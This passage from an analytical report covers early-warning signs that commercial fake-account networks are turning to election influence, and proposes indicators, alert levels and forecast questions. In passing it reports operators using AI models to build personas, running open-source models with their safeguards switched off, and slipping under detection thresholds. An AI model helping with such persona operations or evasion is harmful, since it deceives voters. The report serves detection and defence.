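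| Change of client | Rally Forge; Team Jorge; possibly the Kenyan marketer | Unknown for any single contract; Team Jorge's brochure was years old when reporters exposed it | Firm and client; sometimes an AI provider or readers of campaign finance records | Not in networks that live off readers; ordinary agencies change clients all the time |

### Sales and silences come early but stay hidden

An operator has to control an account before posting from it, so a sale or theft always comes before the new owner's first political message. But sellers hide most of these transfers. Beluri and colleagues found 58 websites that sell accounts. Only 11 showed the handle of any account on offer, and 71% of the listings on those 11 did not link to an account. Someone who watched every open marketplace could therefore have identified fewer than a third of the accounts advertised on those 11 sites. In 65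 posts on underground markets, the researchers saw a handle only once.

Most of what this person found would have nothing to do with elections. About a third of the accounts that Beluri and colleagues could identify had posted scams, most often cryptocurrency frauds or deceptive pleas for likes and follows. The researchers were looking for fraud, so their study does not show how many accounts went to political buyers. Price doesn't distinguish those buyers either, because the median asking price for an X account was $17, which a spammer and a government can both afford.

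The owner of a stolen account may announce the theft. ProPublica's *How China Built a Twitter Propaganda Machine* describes a college footballer whose account began attacking the Hong Kong protesters. "My other account got hacked," she wrote on a replacement account. In late January 2020, as Wuhan went into lockdown, the new operator deleted the Hong Kong posts and began posting about the epidemic, still in Chinese. About a month later, her college and photograph disappeared from the profile. In this case the political posts came before the profile changes, so a monitor waiting for the profile to change would have been more than a month late.

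Accounts can go silent even before they are sold. According to *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act, automated accounts in coordinated campaigns often lie dormant for years before someone activates them. But monitors can notice this silence only if they are already tracking the accounts.

One version of this sign, a long gap between an account's creation and its first visible tweet, can be spotted in a single visit to the profile, without any earlier record. Elmas and colleagues cite Stanford reports on Middle Eastern accounts with gaps of at least three years. The Stanford researchers suspected that the operators had renamed the accounts and wiped their history, but could not prove it without the old names. A person who opened an account in 2015 and first tweeted in 2019 would have the same gap, though.

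### New posts are usually the conversion itself

Followers are most likely to notice a change of subject, but by then the account is already doing its new work. When Rally Forge's accounts turned to the subject of hunting in July 2019, they also began using far fewer hashtags and almost stopped writing their own tweets, replying to other people instead, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. These changes were public, but they started with the new work and so gave no advance warning of it.

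Software misses many of these changes too. Elmas and colleagues tested a tool that compared an account's writing before and after it changed its screen name. The tool caught 57% of the repurposed accounts in the state-linked set and 35.5% in the popular set. Most of the accounts it caught in the state-linked set were from China, perhaps because some of them had switched languages. The researchers thought more text from each account might improve the results.

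Deleting an account's posts looks like a more promising warning sign, since some operators wipe an account before using it, but they also wipe accounts between political jobs. A Russian troll account called Pen_Air became "Blacks4DTrump" and grew from 1,200 to 9,000 followers. After it had posed as a Trump supporter for 11 months, its operator deleted every tweet and turned it into a supposed American with far-right views. The deletion could have warned only of this next identity.

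### A change of language is easier to notice

A new audience is the most useful sign when it comes with a new language, because software can detect the switch in public posts and few genuine users change language overnight. Elmas and colleagues cite a study of twelve Russian troll accounts that posed as British citizens in the Brexit debate. Their profiles had earlier been in German and listed locations in Germany. Like the Spamouflage accounts that returned in English in 2023, the troll accounts already belonged to a political operation. A monitor could have learned from the switch which country the operators were turning to next, but not that a commercial network was becoming political.

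Ordinary spam also makes the sign less reliable. DFRLab regards an extreme mix of languages as typical of automated accounts run for profit, and the Hong Kong archive was full of such accounts. An account that alternates between Arabic and Indonesian, for example, is probably run for advertisers. An account that switches from several languages to just one and stays with it is more suspicious, but there are too few public cases to say how much more.

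A pivot is much harder to spot when the personas keep using the same language. Rally Forge's personas kept the same names and country and still wrote in English when they switched topics from elections to wolves.

### Batches, new names and new clients

Batches of new accounts are better evidence about the supplier than about the buyer. In the Russian data, Thomas and colleagues found bursts of fake registrations in June and August 2011 and again in January 2012, the month after the attack, while genuine sign-ups stayed roughly steady. The seller was evidently creating new stock for all its customers. Twitter could have seen the bursts as they happened, but outsiders sometimes have to rely on repeated wording. For example, the profile descriptions of the early Rally Forge accounts on Twitter used the same format, an activity followed by a place and an exclamation mark.

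Platforms differ in whether outsiders can tell that an account has been renamed. Elmas and colleagues note that Facebook keeps a log of old names and notifies the followers of popular pages, while Reddit doesn't allow name changes at all. Facebook's log did not stop "Fight for Spain". Fraudsters also commonly rename accounts. Thieves have taken over popular YouTube channels and renamed them to look like Tesla's, and used one to make almost $250,000 in a week from a bitcoin scam.

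Of the signs in the table, a change of client is the closest to conversion itself, and the only one that a clickbait network can't show, because it has no client. But most contracts are private, and the public ones can be ambiguous. Uren and colleagues found that Chinese propaganda bodies were issuing tenders as late as 16 August 2019 for contractors to increase the bodies' Twitter following, with targets for particular countries. Twitter exposed the 936 accounts of the Hong Kong network three days later. The tenders show that the state was paying for influence on the platform, but nothing links them to those accounts.

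A network can also take on a political client while keeping its commercial ones. ASPI describes a network of 7,340 accounts that Twitter linked to the youth wing of Turkey's ruling party and to a centralised operation running many hacked accounts. The wider network also promoted cryptocurrency, so a monitor who was waiting for commercial posts to stop might never have seen that sign.

### Every case is one that somebody caught

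The table lists exposed networks, whose operators are probably more careless than the rest. A buyer who deletes the old adverts, keeps the account active and changes its subject gradually may never appear in such a table. According to Elmas and colleagues, most research on fake accounts run by people relies on datasets that Twitter published. Uren and colleagues say Twitter never explained how it chose the accounts in the Hong Kong archive. Verkamp and Gupta, in *Five Incidents, One Theme*, compared five cases of political Twitter spam from 2011 and 2012, but they also started from the political events.

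Which warning signs get recorded also depends on who finds the networks. DiResta writes that the United States has dismantled much of its infrastructure for countering disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. With fewer outside investigators, platforms and AI companies will report a growing share of cases. Login data and prompts may then look like the important signs simply because those companies can see them.

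Investigators also picked the signs after they knew the outcome. The Hong Kong archive contains 3.6 million tweets, and anyone who searches that many for something odd will find it. The resale notice of October 2016 was one advert among many when it appeared, and researchers recognised it as a precursor in 2019, after Twitter had told them which accounts to read. The lead times in the table are therefore close to the longest that hindsight can produce, and someone monitoring accounts in real time would usually get less warning.

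The largest gap in the evidence is the networks that showed the same signs but never turned political. There may be many of them. Only about 3% of the idle Russian accounts took part in the 2011 attack, and repurposed YouTube channels were about as likely to carry politics as other channels. Even the Hong Kong archive contains accounts with little visible political activity. Of its 936 accounts, 618 attacked Guo Wengui and 112 posted about Hong Kong, so at least 206 took part in neither campaign. DFRLab found one account with more than 70,000 tweets, many promoting a website for Clash of Clans players. None of its English or Chinese tweets referred directly to the protests, although it appeared to tag accounts that did.

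Political uses can also go unrecorded. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) counted 29,000 fake trending topics that 212,000 bots created between 2015 and 2022. One was a slogan telling Syrians to get out. Researchers in at least five social media studies mistook it for the work of genuine users, because the operation erased its traces and they could not collect the bots' tweets.

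Some conclusions hold despite these objections because they don't depend on how common any pattern is. A buyer must acquire an account before using it, and new political content will seldom give advance warning, because by the time it appears the network has usually already turned to politics. One example is enough to prove that a profit-seeking network can go quiet, change its name or switch languages, and there are several. The limits on what outsiders can see apply to undetected networks at least as much as to exposed ones.

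We can't conclude from these cases that most converting networks go silent first, or that a network without these signs is safe. Language switches make sense as a warning sign in principle, but the evidence for them comes mainly from Chinese and Russian operators who left their old posts or profiles visible.

### What cheap generation does to each sign

A persona generated for the job has no earlier language to abandon, no adverts to delete and no old name to hide. Audience pivots, deletions and renaming are therefore all weaker warning signs when operators can easily generate new personas. The avatars who said they were "new here" may have been made this way. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian and a Russian campaign that relied on invented journalists and a false think tank, so the operators had no need to convert old identities.

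Operators may have less use for bought followers, too. Clemson University's *Digital Yard Signs* examined a network on X in 2024 whose accounts averaged 23.8 followers, and most of those followers were apparently fake. The accounts only replied to other people, yet a typical reply got several dozen views. Other campaigns need attention only briefly, because an operator who wants people to look up a rumour does not need them to follow an account for years. Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026) introduces a Clemson study that followed Storm-1516's invented stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches.

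No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often influence operators still buy or steal old accounts. The newest broad survey of the trade, by Beluri and colleagues, uses data from the first half of 2024 and doesn't identify the buyers. Recent cases show that the practice continues. Just before the 2026 midterms, Graphika found Chinese-linked operators using an account with posts more than a decade old, and Russia's Matryoshka network has used stolen accounts. Generated text can't replace an account's age. But bought accounts may not be very old, since more than 70% of the accounts that Beluri and colleagues could inspect were less than about three and a half years old.

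Weaker signs will still expose careless operators. In the cases they reviewed for *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found campaigns producing material faster and in greater quantities, whereas they recall that researchers had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated. Operators who publish more can still forget to delete old adverts.

Dormancy may become rarer, because software can keep an otherwise idle account posting at almost no cost. The makers of the Malaysian platform already put their accounts through a "warm-up" period. Analysts would then see months of bland posts instead of a gap, which would be harder to recognize as a warning sign because many genuine users post the same way.

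Content changes will probably cause more false alarms, because a language model can adopt a new position without being told to, as the one behind the PromptPasta accounts may have done.

Batch account creation may be the most durable warning sign. Frenkel, Tan and Volz of The New York Times reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (2026) that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of AI agents, programs that operate software on their own. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on several platforms and filled them with false posts. Operators who create new accounts instead of buying old ones have to register them, and the platform sees each registration.

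But agents can also disguise a batch of accounts. Thomas and colleagues found the Russian stock of accounts through four patterns in names and email addresses, which a language model could easily vary. IP addresses were already a poor guide in 2011, when the attackers had registered 84% of the bots from unique IP addresses.

It is not clear how far this automation has gone. Frenkel and colleagues relied on officials and security researchers, who described the campaigns as crude. Three weeks later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They distinguish a swarm, whose agents coordinate and adapt over time, from a centrally managed network of synthetic personas. Agents that open accounts and post according to a plan could remove most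 of the human work without meeting their definition of a swarm.

Generative AI has added one early sign, the operator's prompts. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, which is about as early as a warning can come. But the operators in the Times investigation had turned to Chinese open-source models, which they could run without any AI company seeing their prompts. In most cases they had also switched off the safeguards against creating fake accounts.

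## Designing a warning system for these networks

The table of precursors was compiled with hindsight, but the designers of a warning system have to choose its signs before anything happens. Intelligence services have worked on this problem since the early Cold War. Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who specialised in warning from 1949 to 1980, wrote a classified textbook about it. *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) is the shorter, public version. Its examples are invasions and missile deployments, so it can offer a working method but no evidence about fake accounts.

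### From a warning problem to an indicator list

Almost any event abroad might matter to a government, so analysts concentrate on a limited number of warning problems, which are situations that could lead to a particular hostile act. Berlin and Southeast Asia were warning problems for many years, while the Taiwan Strait was one only from time to time.

For each problem, analysts list the steps an opponent would have to take, or would probably take, before acting. Grabo names three sources for such an indicator list: logic and long historical experience, the opponent's known doctrine, and the opponent's behaviour in a recent crisis. The entries should be specific, so a list might contain a dozen separate steps in calling up troops instead of "mobilization of manpower". It should also include steps that analysts will probably never see, in case a lucky report reveals one. Grabo reserves the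 word "indication" for evidence that the opponent has actually taken a listed step.

Analysts used to divide military preparations into long-range, intermediate and short-range steps, but they found the division misleading. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May. In 1956, Soviet forces took only a few days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt. The timing of persona networks is just as irregular. The French agency's fake accounts were at most three months old when its sites published their burst of articles on Congo, whereas Spamouflage kept some Facebook profiles for almost four years between campaigns against the same Tibetan leader. An indicator can show how far preparations have gone, but not when the operator will act.

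A good indicator is also rare when nothing is wrong. Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, defines an indicator as a set of observable events that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing they signal were also happening. A new screen name doesn't meet this definition, because more than one in eight of the Twitter accounts that Elmas and colleagues examined had changed theirs. Thirty accounts that share a login address and all switch from Arabic to English in the same week come much closer to meeting it.

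### Why good lists have still failed

Grabo writes that American analysts had signs of coming attacks in 1950, 1956, 1968 and 1973, but too many people would not believe them. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Grabo asked a senior intelligence officer why nobody had been willing to call it probable. The officer said people were afraid of being wrong. Analysts who miss an attack can blame thin evidence, an excuse they don't have when they predict one that never comes.

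In several persona cases, early warnings did not lead to prompt action. Facebook's staff traced a fake left-wing page to Rally Forge's president in 2018 but decided that the firm had broken no rules. Jared Kukura publicly described the firm's hunting accounts about three months before the platforms acted. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings fall on a spectrum between full success and complete failure. Kukura's warning falls in between, because it was accurate and fairly early but did not reach anyone willing to act on it. National Intelligence University (2024) treats the response as part of the purpose of warning, which is to help decision-makers prevent a threat or limit its harm.

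A missed attack tends to produce false alarms afterwards. After failing to foresee the invasion of Czechoslovakia, officials worried for a long time that Moscow would invade Romania too, although there was almost no sign of troops gathering on the Romanian border. Predicting a date is another common cause of false alarms. When the day passes quietly, people relax, and the attack may still come later.

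Demanding proof of every detail also slows a warning. Military analysts took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65, because they wanted firm evidence for each unit. Warning analysts instead treat what they can prove as the minimum. Facebook's automated systems worked more like the military analysts, removing Rally Forge's accounts one at a time. An investigator who finds ten linked accounts should assume that there are more.

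Operators may also try to deceive monitors. In August 1961, Western intelligence had unusually good sources in East Berlin, and the signs suggested that East Germany would cut the whole city off from the surrounding country. Instead, it closed the border inside the city. Grabo thinks the quality of the sources made analysts too confident that someone would leak the plan. Spamouflage's operators have already tried to explain a gap in posting by inventing a relapse of depression. An operator who learned that monitors look for twenty accounts could convert nineteen at a time. Operators could also add obvious bots to a rival's genuine supporters to make them look fake.

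The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of methods for analysts, adds that non-state groups can adapt faster than the people monitoring them. An indicator list for persona networks therefore needs frequent revision. It also needs testing. RAND, a research organisation, found that intelligence agencies had made little effort to assess whether structured methods, such as indicator lists, improve analysis.

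### Choosing the event

A monitor first has to decide which event the system should forecast. One workable definition is that a network of at least ten linked accounts, with no political content in the previous six months, starts posting about a named country's election in the year before the vote. Accounts are linked if there is evidence of a single operator, such as shared logins, reused photographs or identical posts. "Election interference" is too vague, because two people could look at the same accounts and disagree about whether it had happened.

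This definition covers only what observers can see, so it includes operators who post politics for profit. Each case therefore needs a second entry for the motive: profit, client, state or unknown. Excluding the for-profit cases would require a monitor to know the motive before counting the event, and in many cases nobody ever learns it. Only the client and state cases count as conversions.

The definition also misses networks that were political from their first visible posts, such as the AI-generated Trump supporters of 2026, and single renamed pages such as "Fight for Spain", however many followers they have. Counting single large accounts would catch such pages but also many ordinary resales. Cuevas and colleagues' estimate for YouTube implies about 3,500 repurposed channels in three months among the 1.4 million they recorded.

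### Indicators by stage

Published models of online operations help divide the list of warning signs into stages. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) propose a "kill chain", a military term for the sequence of steps in an attack. They reason that spies, scammers and propagandists all go through similar phases, so investigators of different threats can compare notes. According to SoS-VO's short summary, *Meta Proposes Revamped Approach to Online Kill Chain Frameworks*, an operator first needs an asset such as an internet address, email address or phone number, and a way to hide it. Later the operator gathers information, tests the target's defences, carries out the attack, avoids detection and tries to stay in place. DISARM, a public catalogue of disinformation techniques, lists several ways of getting accounts, including creating them and taking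 over other people's.

The kill chain applies to almost every kind of online abuse. This helps investigators but makes forecasting harder, because a propagandist and a seller of fake watches look alike in the early phases. The model also follows one operation from beginning to end, so it has no phase for an operator who switches from selling watches to posting about a senator. The list below adds a stage for that switch. Nobody has tested the list's thresholds, and a monitor would have to adjust them after trying them on old cases.

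| Stage | Indicator | Starting threshold | Who can observe it | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Fake accounts for the target country become dearer | 10% rise in a month, with no similar rise in neighbouring countries | Researchers | A new law on SIM cards |
| Supply | Accounts with an audience in that country change hands | Ten linked accounts in a month | Marketplaces; researchers, for some open listings | Resale to advertisers |
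| Preparation | Someone creates a batch of accounts | Fifteen linked accounts in a day | Platforms | A marketing agency's launch |
| Preparation | Someone asks an AI model to build and "warm up" personas | Fifty personas for one customer | AI companies | Software tests, fiction |
| Change | Accounts move to the same new language or subject and stay there | Ten linked accounts in a month | Platforms; anyone who has listed the accounts | A spammer entering a new market |
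| Change | Accounts take new names and lose their old posts | Ten linked accounts in a month | Platforms; researchers with stored copies | Sale to a shop |
| Political use | Accounts post the same message about the election | Ten linked accounts in a day | Anyone | Clickbait; activists sharing a template |

The fifteen-account threshold is based on Rally Forge, which created fifteen Instagram accounts on 5 August 2019. It is low enough to catch a small firm, but it would probably also catch hundreds of harmless agencies. Platforms could use a higher threshold for accounts that show no other sign of a shared operator.

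The system deliberately omits dormancy as a warning sign because a silent account has no event for a monitor to date, and far too many accounts are silent. But a change of language or subject is more suspicious after a long silence, so reviewers should note the silence in the file.

### What the price of a fake account can show

The signal in the first row of the table is unusual because anyone can monitor it daily. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the text-message codes that platforms require to register an account. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025) calls this market a cornerstone of the wider trade in manipulation and introduces a public index of its prices, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

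According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the researchers identified seventeen vendors, examined the ten with the most web traffic and chose five for the index. A script collects each vendor's price and stock for every combination of country and platform. The index then averages the prices, giving more weight to vendors with more stock.

Because the average is weighted by stock, it can rise even if no vendor raises a price. If one vendor has 900 codes at 10 cents and another has 100 at a dollar, the average is 19 cents. If the first vendor's stock falls to 400, the average becomes 28 cents. Customers may have bought the missing 500 codes, or the vendor may have withdrawn them. A monitor should look at each vendor's price and stock as well as the average.

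Quality also varies by provider. The researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number, since many platforms now block virtual ones. At the average Facebook price of 8 cents, a working account costs about 38 cents from the first provider and 9 cents from the second, if customers also pay for failures. A fall in the listed price might therefore mean only that more codes fail.

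The best evidence for using prices as a warning is that they rise by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the month before national elections. These increases are about 11 and 15 cents at the global average prices of $0.89 and $1.02. The University of Cambridge team found no such pattern on Facebook and Instagram. It attributes the difference to Telegram and WhatsApp accounts displaying a phone number with its country code, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing.

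This limits the price signal to a few platforms, and most of the networks described so far were on others. The signal also gives at most a month's notice, less than some of the other signs gave. An average over 61 elections does not show how many had a price rise, or how often prices rise as much when no election is near. The researchers suspect influence operations because demand seems to rise, but scammers who exploit election news would also need local numbers.

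Laws can also affect the market. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to ban SIM farms, and by that September vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications after Russia outlawed registering accounts for third parties. Prices may not reflect state operators' activity at all, because the team says these operators often rely on their own closed supply. It suspects, however, that they outsource some work to smaller vendors.

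Sale listings for existing accounts can also provide warning signs. A monitor who archives a YouTube channel's listing can compare the channel's old identity with its new one, which typically appeared about a month later in Cuevas and colleagues' data. But most sellers hide the account's name, and the listing does not identify the buyer. Monitors can best use prices to choose which countries deserve more attention, and listings to choose which accounts to archive. Neither prices nor listings provide enough evidence to accuse anyone.

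### Three alert levels

A price rise applies to a whole country, so it should change only how much time the monitors spend there. The other indicators can raise the alert level of a particular network.

| Level | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One supply or preparation indicator | Researchers save the accounts' profiles, posts and visible dates. They publish no names, and the alert lapses after a year without another sign. |
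| Concern | A change indicator plus a supply or preparation indicator | Researchers send the file to the platform, which checks logins, devices and payments. Two reviewers separately write down the best harmless explanation. |
| Warning | Political use by a network already at Concern, or a document linking the network to an election job | The platform removes accounts that break its rules on fakery and informs election officials and anyone under attack. Investigators publish their evidence and give the motive as profit, client, state or unknown. |

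Requiring two kinds of sign for Concern follows from Pherson Associates' definition, since events that are common on their own may rarely occur together. The signs should also have separate causes. If a buyer renames ten accounts and deletes their old posts on the same afternoon, counting that one event as two signs would exaggerate its importance.

The file should include a chronology, which Grabo considers the most useful tool in warning work. Each entry has a date, a short description, a source and a note on its reliability. The date must be when the event happened, because information often arrives late and out of order. A chronology of Rally Forge's accounts would have put the shared photographs of July 2018, the sudden silence that December and the return in July 2019 on one page.

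Under these rules, the firm's network would probably have reached Concern in August 2019, more than a year before the presidential election, because by then it had changed subject and created the batch of Instagram accounts. Facebook would then have had a reason to compare the accounts' logins with the information it already held on the firm. However, the reviewers would have found only hunting posts and might well have concluded that the network was only running a hunting campaign. The network's return to election topics in June 2020 would have triggered a Warning about five months before the vote.

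The system would also have flagged the clickbait sites of Veles if their operators had kept linked accounts. Health pages that switched to American politics in 2015 would look much like a commercial network turning to political influence until somebody checked where the advertising money went. Only TikTok could have determined whether the accounts of the AI-generated Trump supporters had gone through an earlier stage.

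### Who can still watch

No single observer can check every sign on the list. Platforms see logins, devices and creation dates, AI companies see prompts, and researchers see public posts and marketplaces. The US government had two units for this work, the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center in the office of the director of national intelligence. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that the Trump administration had dismantled both, arguing that such programs curtailed free speech. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue complained that the country had cut back its defences while its adversaries' tools improved.

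American intelligence agencies evidently still collect information on foreign campaigns, because people familiar with it described Russian, Chinese and Iranian aims to Drozdiak before the midterms, though they had to do so anonymously. The list above lacks an indicator that only governments could supply, such as an intercepted order from a foreign ministry to a contractor. Without a public office to report such an order, a platform might never learn which of its spam networks had started working for a state.

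OpenAI and Anthropic have partly filled the gap by detecting operations and publishing reports. But they choose which cases to publish and may be reluctant to describe failures of their own safeguards. The operators of a warning system could ask them for regular counts of fake-persona requests by country, including requests that turned out to be commercial. Publishing those counts would expose few customers and would give forecasters the comparison group they lack.

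Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a legal right to some data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers can request internal data through a national regulator if they are studying serious risks in the EU, which include harm to elections. This data could be used to test indicators on past networks, including commercial ones that never turned political. The request process is too slow for live alerts, and a researcher studying only an American election would struggle to qualify. The Act also gives qualifying researchers access to public data, in real time where technically possible. Public data is better suited to daily monitoring, but it does not include logins or deleted posts.

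Anyone can view X's "About this account" panel, which shows an account's country label and username changes. These could support a Concern file, for example if twenty supposed Texans are all labelled with the same foreign country and all changed their usernames in March. The Cambridge team favours country labels but warns that many vendors sell ways around them. A careful operator's accounts will therefore show the expected country, while an honest traveller or VPN user may be labelled with a different one.

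### What a false alarm costs

Real people change their names, delete old posts and take up politics. A baker may start posting about a flour tax, or a football fan may join a protest movement. Exiled journalists hide their past for their own safety, as Human Rights Watch pointed out about X's panel. Volunteers copy a campaign's suggested wording, and some people who posted for Turning Point Action in 2020 used their own names. A small business may lose customers if a platform removes its account by mistake, and a person publicly accused of being a foreign bot has no easy way to prove otherwise.

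Grabo reports that most warning specialists would rather alert a government wrongly several times than miss an attack. That preference makes sense for a surprise invasion, where a false alarm mostly wastes officials' time and damages their credibility. A false alarm about a fake-persona network does much of its harm to people outside the warning system, who may never learn why they lost an account. False alarms would also strengthen the free-speech argument that the Trump administration used when it closed the federal units.

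The safest rule is never to remove an account just because it changes subject. Platforms should act only on evidence that an account portrays an invented person or that someone has stolen or secretly bought it, and outsiders should not name accounts before the Warning level. Elmas and colleagues recommend an expert check of every flagged account. At ten minutes each, checking their 106,548 accounts would take one person about nine years of full-time work, so a monitor has to narrow the list to linked groups before the checks begin.

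People flagged by a warning system also need a way to object. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account and to handle complaints about the decision, but it exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the duty to give reasons. A small shop mistaken for part of a spam network could fall under that exemption, so a warning system should give reasons even where the law does not require them.

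Monitors also have to decide how much to reveal about their methods. Publishing exact thresholds would help operators stay just below them, while keeping everything secret would leave wrongly flagged people unable to contest the method. As a compromise, monitors could publish the kinds of indicator they use, the number of alerts at each level and the number that proved wrong, and let an independent reviewer see the thresholds. Monitors should also need the reviewer's approval to lower the thresholds, especially just after a missed operation, when the pressure to flag more accounts will be greatest.

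## Turning warning signs into election forecasts

The alert levels determine who reviews a network and what they do with the evidence. An election official will also ask how likely a flagged network is to turn political, and whether the coming vote is at more risk than the last one. Answering either question requires numbers that nobody has measured, so the examples below mix real and invented figures.

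### What one sign is worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose monitors watch 10,000 commercial persona networks, and 200 of them (2%) turn to political influence before an election. The warning sign is the deletion of old posts. Elmas and colleagues found it in 32.5% of the repurposed Twitter accounts they studied and 5.4% of other renamed accounts. If the first rate held for networks that turn political and the second for the rest, 65 of the 200 would show the sign, as would about 530 of the other 9,800. A network that shows the sign would then have about an 11% chance (65 in 595) of turning political.

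A network that shows the sign is more than five times as likely to convert as the average network, yet nearly nine in ten alarms are false. For a network without the sign, the chance of converting falls only from 2% to 1.4%, because the other 135 converters did not show it.

Using odds makes it easier to add a second sign. The starting odds are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. Deletion has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 49. A second sign with a ratio near 8, like the follow-back hashtag #FF, raises them to about 47 to 49, a probability of 49%.

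Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two signs are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the chance of having the other, both among converters and among other networks. These two probably tend to occur together. Someone who builds accounts for sale might use follow-back hashtags to gain followers and then delete the posts, whoever the buyer is. If, among networks that had deleted posts, the hashtags were only twice as common in converters as in others, the probability would be 20%. If they were equally common in both, it would stay at 11%.

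Requiring both signs also catches few converters. Only 5.1% of repurposed accounts used #FF, so about three of the 200 converters would show both signs, as would three or four harmless networks. The monitors would have about seven networks to examine closely and would miss about 197 converters.

The table repeats the calculation with a base rate ten times lower.

| Share of networks that convert | Networks with the first sign | Converters among them | Chance after the first sign | Chance after both, if independent |
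|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 595 | 65 | 11% | 49% |
| 0.2% | about 547 | 6 or 7 | 1.2% | 9% |

The monitors do nearly the same amount of work in both rows. Nobody knows the true base rate, so a monitor who reports "11%" without the assumed rate gives readers very little information.

The ratios separate repurposed accounts from merely renamed ones, not political use from commercial use. Cuevas and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.2 for political content on repurposed YouTube channels for sale, which would raise the 2% only to 2.4%.

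The figures also describe single accounts, and a sign is more likely to appear somewhere in a network than on any one account. If each of ten harmless renamed accounts had a 5.4% chance of having lost posts, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of them had. For ten repurposed accounts the chance would be 98%, so the ratio between the two groups would fall from 6 to 2.3. This is a good reason to count a sign only when many linked accounts show it at once.

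### From networks to one election

Officials preparing for an election need to estimate the chance that at least one network will turn political. If ten networks with an audience in the same country have unrelated operators and each has an 11% chance of turning political, the chance that none does is 0.89^10, or 31%, so the chance that at least one does is 69%. If one broker owned all ten and would sell them together or not at all, the chance would be only 11%. Evidence of a shared operator therefore lowers the chance that any network will turn political but raises the damage if it happens.

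When the list of networks is long, it isn't useful to ask whether any of them will turn to political influence. Even at the 0.2% rate, about twenty out of 10,000 networks would do so. A useful question has to be about how many will, or whether someone can prove that one did.

Past elections offer another starting point. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* reports that a Turing Institute study found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, or 17%. That share was bound to be too low, because the 112 included elections later in 2024 that had not yet taken place. It also covers any AI-enabled interference, not only persona networks, and does not show whether the accounts had a commercial past.

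### Writing questions that can be answered

People can score a forecast only if they agree afterwards on what happened, and loose wording makes that hard. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, one market defined a "major deepfake scandal" partly by whether many people still believed the fake after it was exposed, with no threshold for how many.

 

In another Manifold market, on whether a party would use a cloned voice to fake damaging audio of an opponent, the person trying to settle the bet was "inclined to resolve No by default" and asked whether anyone had sources to the contrary.

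The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts from the public, offers a better example. It asked whether any of Meta's 2023 threat reports would indicate that a large language model may have been used in an influence operation. The rules named the web page where the reports appear and counted reports that such use "may" have happened. They excluded malware that posed as a language model and delayed the answer until after the year's last report.

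The two questions below follow that model and concern the US presidential election of 7 November 2028. Both use the warning system's definition of an event, in which at least ten linked accounts start posting about a country's election after six months with no political content.

| | Attribution question | Switching question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will a platform, an AI company or a government publicly attribute a converted commercial network that posted about the election? | Will more than 1% of the commercial networks on a list fixed on 7 November 2027 start posting about the election? |
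| What counts as "yes" | A published report that describes at least ten linked accounts, gives evidence of their earlier commercial use, and calls a state or paying client at least the "likely" source of the political posts | Saved copies of the posts, which two reviewers have judged separately |
| What does not count | Anonymous briefings, accusations by candidates, and wording such as "consistent with" | Single renamed pages, and networks that a platform removed before they switched |
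| Motive | Client or state only | Any, with the motive recorded as profit, client, state or unknown |
| Deadline | 7 November 2029 | Posts up to election day; reviewers finish by 31 January 2029 |

The word "likely" matters because careful investigators seldom make stronger attributions. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI wrote that one cluster of accounts "likely originated in China". A rule that required certainty would exclude most attributions that AI companies publish.

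The attribution question does not count findings by research firms such as Graphika, because they cannot see logins or payments. Counting them would produce more "yes" answers on weaker evidence. This choice would already have mattered in 2026, when the closest thing to a converted commercial account in the midterms was a Philippine culture account. It would not have counted because it was a single account, Graphika found it, and nobody could establish whether it had changed hands.

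### Why "no" can be wrong

The attribution question can resolve "no" even if a network converted. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a commercial network converts before the election, a 50% chance that someone with access to the evidence then notices, and a 50% chance that anyone who notices publishes in time. The chance of a "yes" is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. After a "no", there is still a 53% chance that a conversion happened. These inputs are invented, but any plausible figures have a similar effect.

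If companies and governments published half as often, the chance of a "yes" would drop to 7.5%, and a reader comparing two elections might wrongly conclude that the threat had halved.

Reports often arrive late. Appel and colleagues included removals up to 3 November 2021, exactly a year after election day, to cover networks that Meta discovered only after the 2020 US vote. The attribution question stays open for a year for the same reason. A one-year window would still have missed Facebook's finding about the fake left-wing page of 2018, which the public learned of almost three years later.

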